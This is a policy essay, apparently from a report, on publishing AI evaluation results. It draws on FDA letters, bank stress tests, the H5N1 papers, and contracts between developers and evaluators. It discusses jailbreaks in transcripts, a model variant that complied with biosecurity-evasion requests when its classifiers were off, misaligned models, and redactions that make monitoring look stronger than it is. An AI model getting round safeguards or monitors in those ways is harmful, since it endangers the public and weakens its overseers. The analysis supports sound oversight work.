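Dye's model would predict the gap between the columns, since a company can hide a letter more easily if nobody knows that it exists. The gap isn't strong evidence for the model, though, because the letters differ in other ways. An incomplete application is an earlier and often smaller setback than a rejection, so companies may have thought it less worth announcing.

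Companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 refuse-to-file letters, while private companies disclosed one of 35, and that company was preparing to go public. Listed companies risk lawsuits if they mislead investors. An AI developer whose shares aren't traded faces less of that pressure, so the 14% in the earlier study may overestimate how much such a developer would volunteer.

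The FDA eventually published 29 of the 103 refuse-to-file letters, typically almost three years after sending them. All 29 were for drugs it had since approved, and 66 letters were still secret in July 2019. The public therefore saw mainly the problems that companies had solved. An AI regulator that published adverse findings only after the developer had fixed them would leave a similarly flattering record.

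Both research teams were mostly FDA staff, and the FDA now cites the 2015 study in support of publishing. Coding the letters also takes judgement. Chahal and colleagues had two people code them independently, and the two agreed 91% of the time. The team counted even a partial mention as disclosure, so the true figures may be even lower. Nobody outside the agency could have repeated either study when it came out, because the letters were secret.

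### The FDA publishes its letters, with interruptions

In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters into a public database. All of them concerned products it had later approved, and it had already published most of them elsewhere (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The FDA made a bigger change that September, when it promised to release new letters promptly after sending them and published 89 letters from 2024 onwards about applications that were pending or that companies had withdrawn.

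*FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise, warned that investors could now compare a company's announcement with the FDA's own reasons, and that any discrepancy might be used in a lawsuit or an enforcement action. Publication should therefore influence what companies say even if few people read the letters, because a company drafting a press release has to allow for the FDA's letter appearing a few days later. The warning doesn't show whether companies actually changed their announcements, but someone could repeat the 2015 comparison with letters sent since September 2025 to see whether companies now admit to more.

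In April 2026 the FDA paused releases under the policy after the law firm Covington & Burling, acting for an unnamed drug maker, petitioned it to notify companies before publishing so that they could contest the redactions. The FDA confirmed the pause in July and resumed publication days later, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency appeared to have paused again by 12 November.

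Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, told a conference in June 2026 that the FDA violates its own regulations and the federal law on how agencies make decisions by publishing letters about unapproved drugs, according to RAPS's *Expert: FDA’s real-time release of CRLs may violate law, hinder discussion with sponsors*. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reports that the FDA has since planned a new rule to allow such releases.

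Publication also takes staff time. An FDA task force proposed publishing the letters in 2010, but the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, favoured the idea but decided against it. He later said the obstacle was the staff time needed for redaction, not the industry's objections. AI regulators deal with far fewer models than the FDA does drugs, so the burden should be smaller, but an evaluation with thousands of transcripts takes longer to redact than a letter. An AI regulator would do well to settle its legal powers and its redaction procedure before it promises to publish.

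Publication also opens the regulator to scrutiny. In the introduction to its database, *Complete Response Letters*, the FDA promises the public "significant insight into the agency's decisions". With enough letters, a company can check whether the FDA demanded more of its drug than of a competitor's, and patients can ask whether the agency was too strict or too lenient. Readers of the joint US and UK report on o1 could likewise see that it gave two different figures for the same hacking test. Outsiders cannot make such checks under the current US federal framework, because the results stay inside government.

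### The case against publishing, from bank stress tests

In a stress test, a supervisor estimates whether a bank would have enough capital to survive a severe recession. The law requires these tests of the largest US banks, and economists have long argued about whether to publish each bank's results. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) identifies two main benefits of publishing them. Investors can demand better terms from risky banks, which gives banks a reason to take fewer risks, and the public can hold the supervisor to account.

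Goldstein and Sapra also describe four costs of publication. It can stop banks from sharing risks with one another, lead them to make poor decisions for the sake of a good result, and make investors overreact to public news. It can also discourage traders from gathering their own information, which leaves supervisors with less to learn from market prices. On balance, Goldstein and Sapra still favour publication because they think it makes the financial system as a whole more stable, though it may make individual banks less efficient.

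The argument about sharing risks is the least intuitive of these, so an example may help. Suppose ten banks each need 100 to survive. They can raise money by selling their assets, which are worth 130 at a strong bank and 80 at a weak one, but neither banks nor investors know which banks are strong. If seven are strong, the assets are worth 115 on average, so investors will pay any bank that much and all ten survive. Publishing each bank's result would cause the three weak ones to fail, because investors would then pay them only 80.

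If only three of the ten banks are strong, their average assets fall to 95. Publishing nothing then causes all ten to fail, while publishing every result saves the three strong ones. The supervisor can save seven by identifying three weak banks and passing the rest. The three strong and four weak banks that pass have average assets of about 101, so they all survive. In a formal model of this kind by Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner, the best policy can be full, partial or no disclosure, depending on the state of the banks.

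This argument for vagueness works well for banks but poorly for AI. Investors' confidence makes a bank safer, and a bank can fail because depositors lose confidence in it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Avoiding the slippery slope toward a bank run* warns that supervisors could set off a run by publishing the results of tests meant to prevent one. Customers' confidence doesn't help a model's safeguards block attacks. A vague pass would protect the sales of a developer with weak safeguards and leave its customers exposed.

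The concern about gaming the test applies much more directly to AI. Banks that know exactly how a supervisor calculates losses can arrange their business to look good in the calculation. AI developers can train a model on published test questions, or on very similar ones. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, Goldstein and Sapra recommend that the US Federal Reserve keep its test models secret so that banks don't "study to the test". They also recommend publishing each bank's exposures by asset type, country and maturity so that investors can judge whether a bank cheated. An AI regulator could similarly keep its test items private and publish the scores, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the version tested. Private items reduce the problem but don't remove it, since a developer that knows the general type of question can still train for it.

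Publication may also make companies less open with the people who test them. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* distinguishes between stress tests and routine annual examinations on this point. Publishing the results of a routine examination could make it harder for the supervisor to collect information, presumably because examiners depend on what bankers tell them. AI evaluators similarly depend on developers for early access, versions of the model with weaker safeguards, and engineers who will explain why a test went wrong. A developer that expects every admission to become public may answer only the questions it has to. It may also run fewer tests of its own, so that it has fewer results it could be made to publish.

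Publication can discourage developers from cooperating with testing, especially when testing is voluntary. A developer that dislikes publication can withdraw from a voluntary programme, and then there are no results for anyone to learn from. Under a mandate it cannot withdraw, but it can still be slow and unhelpful. The regulator can reduce this problem by publishing results while keeping its conversations with the developer confidential.

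Some economists think worries about publishing stress tests are largely misplaced. In 2020 the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from an extra set of tests about the Covid-19 pandemic. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti replied in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that "the main point of a supervisory stress test is disclosure" and that withholding the results would weaken the credibility of the whole programme. Their argument is strongest for a regulator that has published before, because investors will wonder what changed. It would apply to an AI institute that published results for several models and then withheld them for the next.

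Readers may also treat a narrow pass as a general certificate. A bank that passes a stress test has only been shown to withstand one hypothetical recession. Likewise, a model that does well in a hacking test may still have weak safeguards against biological misuse. Withholding the result avoids this misunderstanding but also deprives readers of useful information. A regulator can instead publish the verdict alongside a list of the subjects it did not test, written in language customers can understand.

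### Whether publication builds trust

Governments often cite public trust as a reason for publishing, as the UK government did for its pooled AI results. In the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), Lowell Zeta, a deputy commissioner, links publication to an official call for transparency to rebuild trust in federal health agencies. Neither provides measurements of trust before and after publication.

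No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of publishing AI test results on public trust. Asking people whether they would trust AI more if governments tested it would not separate the effect of testing from the effect of publication, or show how a bad result would change their trust.

In a suitable experiment, researchers would tell all participants that a government had tested a model, then vary what else they learned. Some would hear nothing more, some would get the verdict, and some would get the scores with an explanation. Of those given a result, half would see a good one and half an adverse one. The researchers would then ask separately about trust in the model, its developer and the regulator. Trust in one could easily fall while trust in another rose, because someone who reads that a safeguard failed ought to trust the model less but may think better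 of the regulator for disclosing it.

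## How a published result can help an attacker

A published finding that a model's safeguards failed can help attackers choose that model as well as help customers avoid it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom set out to catalogue such risks, not to weigh them against the benefits of information. The security objection best fits the type he calls "enemy hazard", in which an opponent becomes stronger by learning something. How much a published result strengthens an attacker depends largely on how detailed it is.

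### What each level of detail gives away

An attacker learns little from the news that a test took place, beyond the test's subject. A published verdict is more useful because it can show which model to try first, which makes it an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and must search for a good one, so pointing to a promising option shortens the search even if every fact about it was already public. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) is an example. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, regularly sends 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers and publishes how often they refuse the hazardous ones. An attacker could use the same charts that help a university choose a safe model to find the models that refuse least often. This probably helps the attacker only a little, because the models are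 already on the market and trying several takes little time.

A published score can create an idea hazard, a risk that comes from a general idea even without detailed instructions. Bostrom noted that merely showing that something is possible, such as building a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed at it. If a model completes a task that no earlier model could, attackers learn from its score that the attempt is worth making. They learn almost nothing from a score close to last year's, and a low score may discourage them.

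A description of methods can cover how testers measured a behaviour, or how they got the model to produce it. The number of questions, the marking scheme and the margin of error help anyone who wants to check the result, but not an attacker. The wording that got past a refusal, or the extra training that removed it, is much closer to instructions for an attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, draws a similar line for biology tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing most methods of analysis, but sharing details of "model enhancements", such as added tools or fine-tuning, only within trusted networks. Many experts wanted details of the enhancements published too. The Forum suggests that developers could publish the hours they spent on enhancement, or its general principles, without the technique.

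Test items and transcripts are the clearest examples of a data hazard. Bostrom uses this term for specific data that create risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A question about a dangerous procedure may have to describe part of it, and the answer key supplies the rest. A transcript may contain a working jailbreak.

### How much risk a disclosure adds

Attackers may already know much of what a test report contains. What matters is therefore the marginal risk, meaning the risk that a disclosure adds to what exists without it. One way to estimate it is to multiply three quantities:

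marginal risk = N × U × H

The expected harm from publishing a result is N × U × H, where N is the chance that the result is new to a capable attacker, U is the chance that the attacker can use it, given their access to the model, and H is the harm if they do. A low value for any of the three can make the product small. If a jailbreak is already circulating on public forums, N is close to zero. If a weakness exists only in a test version that never left the developer's servers, U is close to zero. If a jailbreak only makes a chatbot swear, H is close to zero.

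The formula is easy to misuse, because the people most able to use a disclosure are often the ones who already know it. Suppose an evaluator is considering whether to publish a transcript, and guesses at these values for three kinds of reader:

| Reader | N | U | N × U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Novice | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Trained person with no experience of jailbreaks | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

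Most of the added risk from publishing a transcript comes from people who have enough training to act on the answer it contains but might not have got that answer without help. Experts already know the answer, and novices could not carry out the rest of the attack, so an evaluator who considers only one of these groups will conclude that the transcript adds little.

Nobody has good measurements of N or U, and for biological weapons H is so large that small errors in either one matter. If a disclosure has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths. Calling an attack unlikely is therefore less reassuring in biology than in most subjects. The formula also leaves out the harm that a warning may prevent, for example by prompting a company to add a filter, and the evaluator has to weigh that benefit against the risk.

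### Hosted models and open weights

How much a published result helps an attacker depends heavily on how people get the model. In autumn 2026, OpenAI let SecureBio test GPT-6.2 Astra, a model OpenAI hosts, before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant rarely refused requests to help evade biosecurity screening when the system's biological classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous biology, were switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

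SecureBio published this on 2 December, 15 days after the model's release. The public learned of a real adverse finding, and attackers gained very little, because they had no access to the early variant and the version on sale refused the requests. OpenAI's fix had brought U close to zero before SecureBio published.

A fix of this kind may not last. SecureBio has found that the same hosted model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models in its charts changed little between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to about 57%. That change made the model more useful, and it is weak evidence of how the model handles hazardous prompts. Still, a refusal rate measured at launch may soon be out of date for attackers and customers alike.

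Before a developer releases an open-weight model, outsiders don't have the weights, so an attacker can't yet use a published result against it. Publishing a verdict at this stage carries little security risk, and the developer can still act on the verdict. Publishing a working attack is more dangerous, because an attacker can save it for release day.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how its researchers fine-tuned the open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, because somebody else might do so after release. They compared the fine-tuned model with existing models and found that it did less well than o3, OpenAI's own hosted model. This voluntary test measured the marginal risk of releasing a model, not of publishing a result, but the two are connected. If an open-weight model adds little to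 what attackers already have, they also gain little from reading that finding.

Once the weights are public, U is high and stays high, because people can run the model on their own machines, where no developer can watch for misuse or close an account. But N falls over time, because anyone can repeat the test. For example, CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 used public attacks, so a competent outsider could have run something like it.

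| Type of model | Can attackers use a weakness now? | Can the developer remove it? | What withholding the details achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Yes, until the developer fixes it | Yes | Protects people during the repair |
| Open-weight, not yet released | No | Yes | Stops attackers preparing for the release |
| Open-weight, released | Yes, indefinitely | Not from existing copies | Buys time until someone repeats the test |

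An evaluator that withholds a result cannot be sure how long the weakness will stay secret. Suppose there is a 20% chance each month that somebody else discovers and publishes it. The secret then lasts five months on average, and the chance that it lasts a year is 0.8¹², or about 7%. The real rate could be much higher for a popular model and a simple test, or much lower for a biology test that needs private questions and expert graders. An attacker who discovers the weakness will probably not announce it, so the evaluator cannot tell when it is no longer secret.

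The time gained by withholding a result is also less useful with a released open-weight model than with a hosted one, because the developer cannot use it to repair the copies. A company that runs the model for its own customers could use the time to add a filter, and the owner of vulnerable software could use it to write a patch. But if the evaluator keeps the result secret from everyone, these defenders lack the information too. Withholding details of a released open-weight model therefore makes sense mainly if the evaluator privately warns some defenders in the meantime.

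### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Biologists argued publicly about withholding methods long before AI evaluators did. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on modified forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research* that the board had no legal power over publication.

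According to the *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board first recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government promised to work on a way to give those details securely to people with a legitimate need for them. All 23 members voted for the recommendation, writes Holtcamp (2012) in *One Study, Two Paths*. The journals agreed, although *Science* wanted a written plan for how responsible scientists would get the missing parts. The board mainly feared deliberate misuse. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* adds that it also worried, to a lesser degree, about whether other laboratories could repeat the work safely.

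Three months later the board changed its mind, voting unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives several reasons. The researchers had supplied new data and explanations, and the majority now thought the papers were not "immediately enabling", because the mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence from the field also suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as hiding information with public health benefits, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic.

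There was also a practical reason. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that redaction could not work because no good international system existed for sending the details to those who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries had called for full publication at the end of a meeting at the World Health Organization.

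The six dissenters read the same Fouchier manuscript and concluded that it was immediately enabling. They thought the modified viruses appeared as pathogenic as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, since natural viruses might evolve along other paths and existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible strain in time. They therefore disagreed with the majority about both U and H. Eighteen experts with access to the authors and a classified briefing could not agree on these values, so an AI evaluator working alone to a deadline should not be too confident in its own estimates.

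The board had critics on both sides. Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* quotes an opponent of the original request, who objected that scientists publish papers so that others can duplicate the findings, and that Fouchier's result enabled nothing except more experiments. After the reversal, Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a leaked letter that officials at the National Institutes of Health had designed the meeting to produce that result. He wrote that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research themselves, and that nobody from frontline disease control had spoken. The letter was reported in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) by CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes. The agency rejected the charge,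 and its official Amy Patterson replied in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) that some of his claims rested on misunderstandings and that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

Both papers appeared in 2012. The failure of redaction is probably the most useful part of this history for AI. The board asked for redaction before anyone had set up a way to share the withheld details, so redaction would have kept those details from health officials as well as from terrorists. An AI regulator that plans to withhold methods needs a list of people who may receive them, and someone to run it, before the first alarming result. The board also concluded that institutions should manage such risks early in the research, rather than when a manuscript is ready.

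The comparison with the flu papers is limited because they reported research that scientists had chosen to do, not an evaluation of a product. A developer can also repair a hosted model so that a published attack no longer works, whereas nobody could repair the virus. Released open-weight models are more like the virus in this respect. The board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques, so other laboratories might have reached similar results without reading either paper.

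### Scores in public, questions in private

AI companies and evaluators now tend to publish biology scores while keeping the questions private. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, which asks about practical laboratory work and troubleshooting. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. This makes a leak of the questions less dangerous, but it also means the score measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon. The test has 279 questions, of which 172 require images. Beam's developers used only the other 107, so their result is not comparable with a score on the full test.

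Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) includes a full VCT result. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, under a framework it also uses to comply with Californian law and the EU code, so the reporting is not purely voluntary. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the VCT, against an average of 22.1% for human experts. An attacker learns almost nothing from this, since the previous Mythos had scored 59%.

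The card also shows that some details of method are harmless and useful. Anthropic had updated its version of the test, and disclosed the scores of two older models under both versions:

| Model | Old version of the test | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |

The change reversed the order of the two models. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and readers can now see why a gap of three or four points deserves little weight. Anthropic also tested whether the model could design DNA that evades manufacturers' screening. It reported that the model met every criterion for one in ten pathogens, and added that the grading might pass designs that would not work and fail some that would. Readers can learn from this how far to trust the test without learning how to evade screening.

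The other reason to keep questions private is contamination, which happens when a model has trained on the test. Suppose a model could answer half of 100 questions without having seen them, but 20 of the questions and their answers were in its training data. It will get those 20 right and about half of the other 80, for a score of 60% instead of 50%. In a capability test, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In a safeguard test, contamination can make the model look safer than it is, because a model trained to refuse the published requests will score well even if it still complies with similar ones.

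OpenAI has avoided contamination by using unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model predicts the outcomes of biology experiments, using 21 results that OpenAI collected from seven academics. No model could have trained on those results if the academics kept them private, but each one loses this advantage when its owner publishes it, and there are only 21. Another test in the card used three harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones, which makes the test items less hazardous but leaves more doubt about how the model would do with the dangerous ones.

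*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests that would make tests with private questions easier to verify. The checklist includes the number of questions, the marking method, the safeguards that were active and at least one sample question with an answer. Developers may leave out sensitive details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. The public then has to trust the independent body, but no longer has to rely on the developer alone.

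An outside review of Anthropic's card suggests how much readers can work out without such a statement. The *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees, on the public evidence, that Mythos 5.1 probably cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Because Anthropic had published the model's budget for one test, the reviewers could estimate that human participants had two to ten times the resources, which might have made the model look weaker than it was. They needed more information to settle this. They also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of this risk, and noted that only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons. These criticisms would help Anthropic and other evaluators improve their tests, and contain nothing that would help anyone make a weapon.

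In hacking, developers more often name the tests. Anthropic's card covers four, including ExploitBench and one based on the Firefox browser, and the company states that the new model beats Claude Opus 5 on almost all its hacking tests. Developers are probably more open here because defenders can act on the results. The owner of a program can patch a flaw, sometimes within days, and a high score is a reason to do so quickly. A vaccine takes much longer. Hacking test items can still be dangerous if they include unfixed flaws, and a successful jailbreak needs the same care in either subject.

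### Are vague warnings worth giving?

If evaluators withhold everything that might help an attacker, the public may learn only that a model poses "high" biological risk. Critics can reasonably object that such a warning alarms people without informing them. It is unclear how much these warnings alarm people, but they give readers little to act on. A hospital that reads one cannot tell whether the danger comes from the model's knowledge or from weak safeguards, whether older models pose the same danger, or whether to stop using the product.

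Suppressing a result may not improve security. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

The Frontier Model Forum's advice has a related problem. The Forum reports that some experts want developers to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since outsiders need to check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish only its overall risk level. Both practices are sensible, but together they mean that an unusually thin report would reveal a bad result. Evaluators can avoid this by deciding before the test which details they will publish, as UK AISI may have done for biology in 2024. They would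 still need an exception for exploitable weaknesses, which the Forum advises against publishing until the developer has fixed them. It suggests that specific details might become shareable after the fix or after a set period such as 12 months.

In most cases, evaluators can give a useful warning without giving instructions. For Mythos 5.1, they could report in a short public statement that the model answered 58% of a set of questions on practical virology, compared with 22% for experts, and that its predecessor did about as well. They could add that the version on general sale has extra safeguards against such uses, and that the questions contain no explicitly hazardous material and do not test whether anyone could make a weapon.

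The context of a test score is as important as the score itself. "Beats experts at virology" would alarm many readers, but biology experts who tried to plan attacks with the model gave it a median usefulness rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far biosecurity test scores are from estimates of real-world risk. A bare number can mislead the public about as badly as a vague warning. Critics are therefore right to ask for more than "high risk", but the public mostly lacks comparisons and the limits of the results, which evaluators can publish without revealing any test questions.

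## Trade secrets, redactions and the evaluator's right to publish

Developers ask evaluators to leave out details for commercial as well as security reasons. An outside evaluator normally gets access to an unreleased model or a developer's internal records under a contract, which largely determines what the evaluator may publish. Developers and evaluators have so far signed these contracts voluntarily. Much of what outsiders know about the contracts comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports about its own models.

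### What counts as a trade secret in an evaluation

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, even valuable and closely guarded information is not a trade secret if others could readily find it out by proper means, including reverse engineering. A score on an outside test is therefore not normally a trade secret once the model is on sale, because any customer who has the test can run it on the model. Before release, the score can be commercially sensitive because it would reveal to rivals that a new model is coming and roughly how good it is, but this objection to publishing no longer applies once the model is released.

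Other things that an evaluator sees can stay valuable for years.

| What the evaluator sees | What a rival could learn | Why it matters for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Score on an outside test | Very little after release | It can show a dangerous capability |
| Architecture and training methods | How to build a similar model | Training may have taught the model to cheat |
| Computing power used | What the developer spends its money on | It helps predict how fast capabilities will grow |
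| Internal tools | How to make researchers more productive | They show how much research AI already does |
| Unreleased products | What to compete with next | Existing tests may not cover them |
| Monitoring systems | Methods worth copying | They determine whether staff would notice misbehaviour |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing power and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. A developer can redact details of its monitoring systems on either commercial or security grounds, since a competitor might want to copy a good system and someone trying to misuse the model would want to find its gaps.

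Contracts can also protect much more than trade secrets. When METR studied Anthropic's research in October 2026, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the results, without having to show that it was a trade secret. That would include a staff survey or a list of embarrassing incidents, even if no rival could profit from either.

### When the evidence about risk is itself secret

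Evaluators can often show that a model is dangerous without using anything the developer owns. For example, outsiders wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, so the questions contain none of the developer's trade secrets. Trade secrets become a problem when the evidence consists of the developer's own records.

The hardest case is probably measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research. If a company's models do much of the work of building their successors, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can test them. No outside test measures this well, so an evaluator has to look at how the company's researchers work and how quickly its unreleased models improve, which is also what a rival would most like to know.

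In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

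Anthropic's reason has merit, because someone who worries that AI research is moving too fast should not want every developer to learn how one of the fastest developers works. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers who can't see the evidence can't tell which redactions were necessary for safety. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have interpreted it differently if they had been able to see it.

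Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a general problem with relying on an evaluator's verdict. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. A financial auditor can publish a short opinion on a company's accounts because accountants have agreed on how to check them, but AI evaluators have no such agreement, so their readers need to see more of the reasoning.

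Withheld evidence can also change the conclusion. In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

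Redactions can mislead readers even when every published statement is true. Suppose a developer publishes ten incidents in which its model misbehaved, and its monitoring system caught nine of them. The private version of the report describes ten more, of which the system caught three. Someone who reads only the public version would conclude that the system catches 90% of incidents, while an evaluator who has read both would say 60%. The developer may have had a good reason to withhold each of the ten, perhaps because they involved unreleased products, but the public would still overestimate the monitoring system.

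In its review, METR told readers which way the withheld examples pointed, which was the most useful thing it could disclose without describing them. Readers of Anthropic's public report alone would not have known there was anything to correct for.

### From the contract to the published text

Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluator sign a confidentiality agreement. The developer has more bargaining power, because it can give access to another evaluator or to none. The agreement settles which information is confidential, whether the evaluator may reveal that it did the work, and who makes the final decision on redactions. These terms can mislead readers. If a developer may withdraw halfway through and the evaluator may not disclose this, the public will see only the evaluations that developers were willing to let finish.

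Evaluators can make leaks less likely without giving the developer any control over what they write. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Apollo Research, another evaluator, shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. It also refuses work that would misrepresent its results, which gives it a reason to reject a bad contract.

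Publication terms also determine what may count as evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Under the terms Apollo announced, it cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This protects OpenAI from a report based on one employee's mistaken remark, but it also lets OpenAI keep out an accurate remark that Apollo cannot establish independently. Apollo is allowed to tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how that limits its conclusions.

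The developer then reads the draft, which is useful to everyone because evaluators make mistakes and may not recognise a secret. Often there are two documents to review, the developer's report on its own model and the evaluator's opinion of that report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. An evaluator needs both to judge whether the public version is fair, because with only the redacted one it is in much the same position as the public.

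Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request redactions after reading the draft. OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The rule is sensible but may be hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding about a company's internal systems nearly always rests on something confidential. A developer that wants to remove an embarrassing finding can therefore usually cite confidentiality as the reason.

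A developer can mislead readers by leaving out a few words about uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

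The public sentence was defensible because Anthropic's best estimate was below two. But a reader would probably have imagined something like 1.4 and would not have guessed that the company considered more than two plausible. A rival would also probably have gained little from reading "roughly two". Rounding a figure or giving a range often protects a secret about as well as removing the figure. If a passage is sensitive because it describes an unreleased product, the evaluator can publish it after the release.

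In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A small difference in wording about the speed of research can therefore affect whether a reader thinks the company should already have acted.

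If an evaluator and a developer disagree about a redaction, the developer usually wins. News reports gave different impressions of how Anthropic's agreement with METR handles this. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both can be true if the evaluator controls its conclusions and the developer controls which of its confidential facts are published. The evaluator can still disclose that it was overruled, or refuse to publish a text it considers misleading.

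A developer may also revise its report after the evaluator has reviewed it. After METR criticised a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic planned to revise the public version. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes, with an appendix explaining the differences. It promised another update if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinion. Readers who saw only the final versions could not have known what METR first objected to or how Anthropic responded.

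These contracts don't prevent all criticism. In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still concluded, using non-public material from Anthropic, that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. But this review was published, and outsiders cannot count the evaluations that weren't.

### The argument over editorial control in autumn 2026

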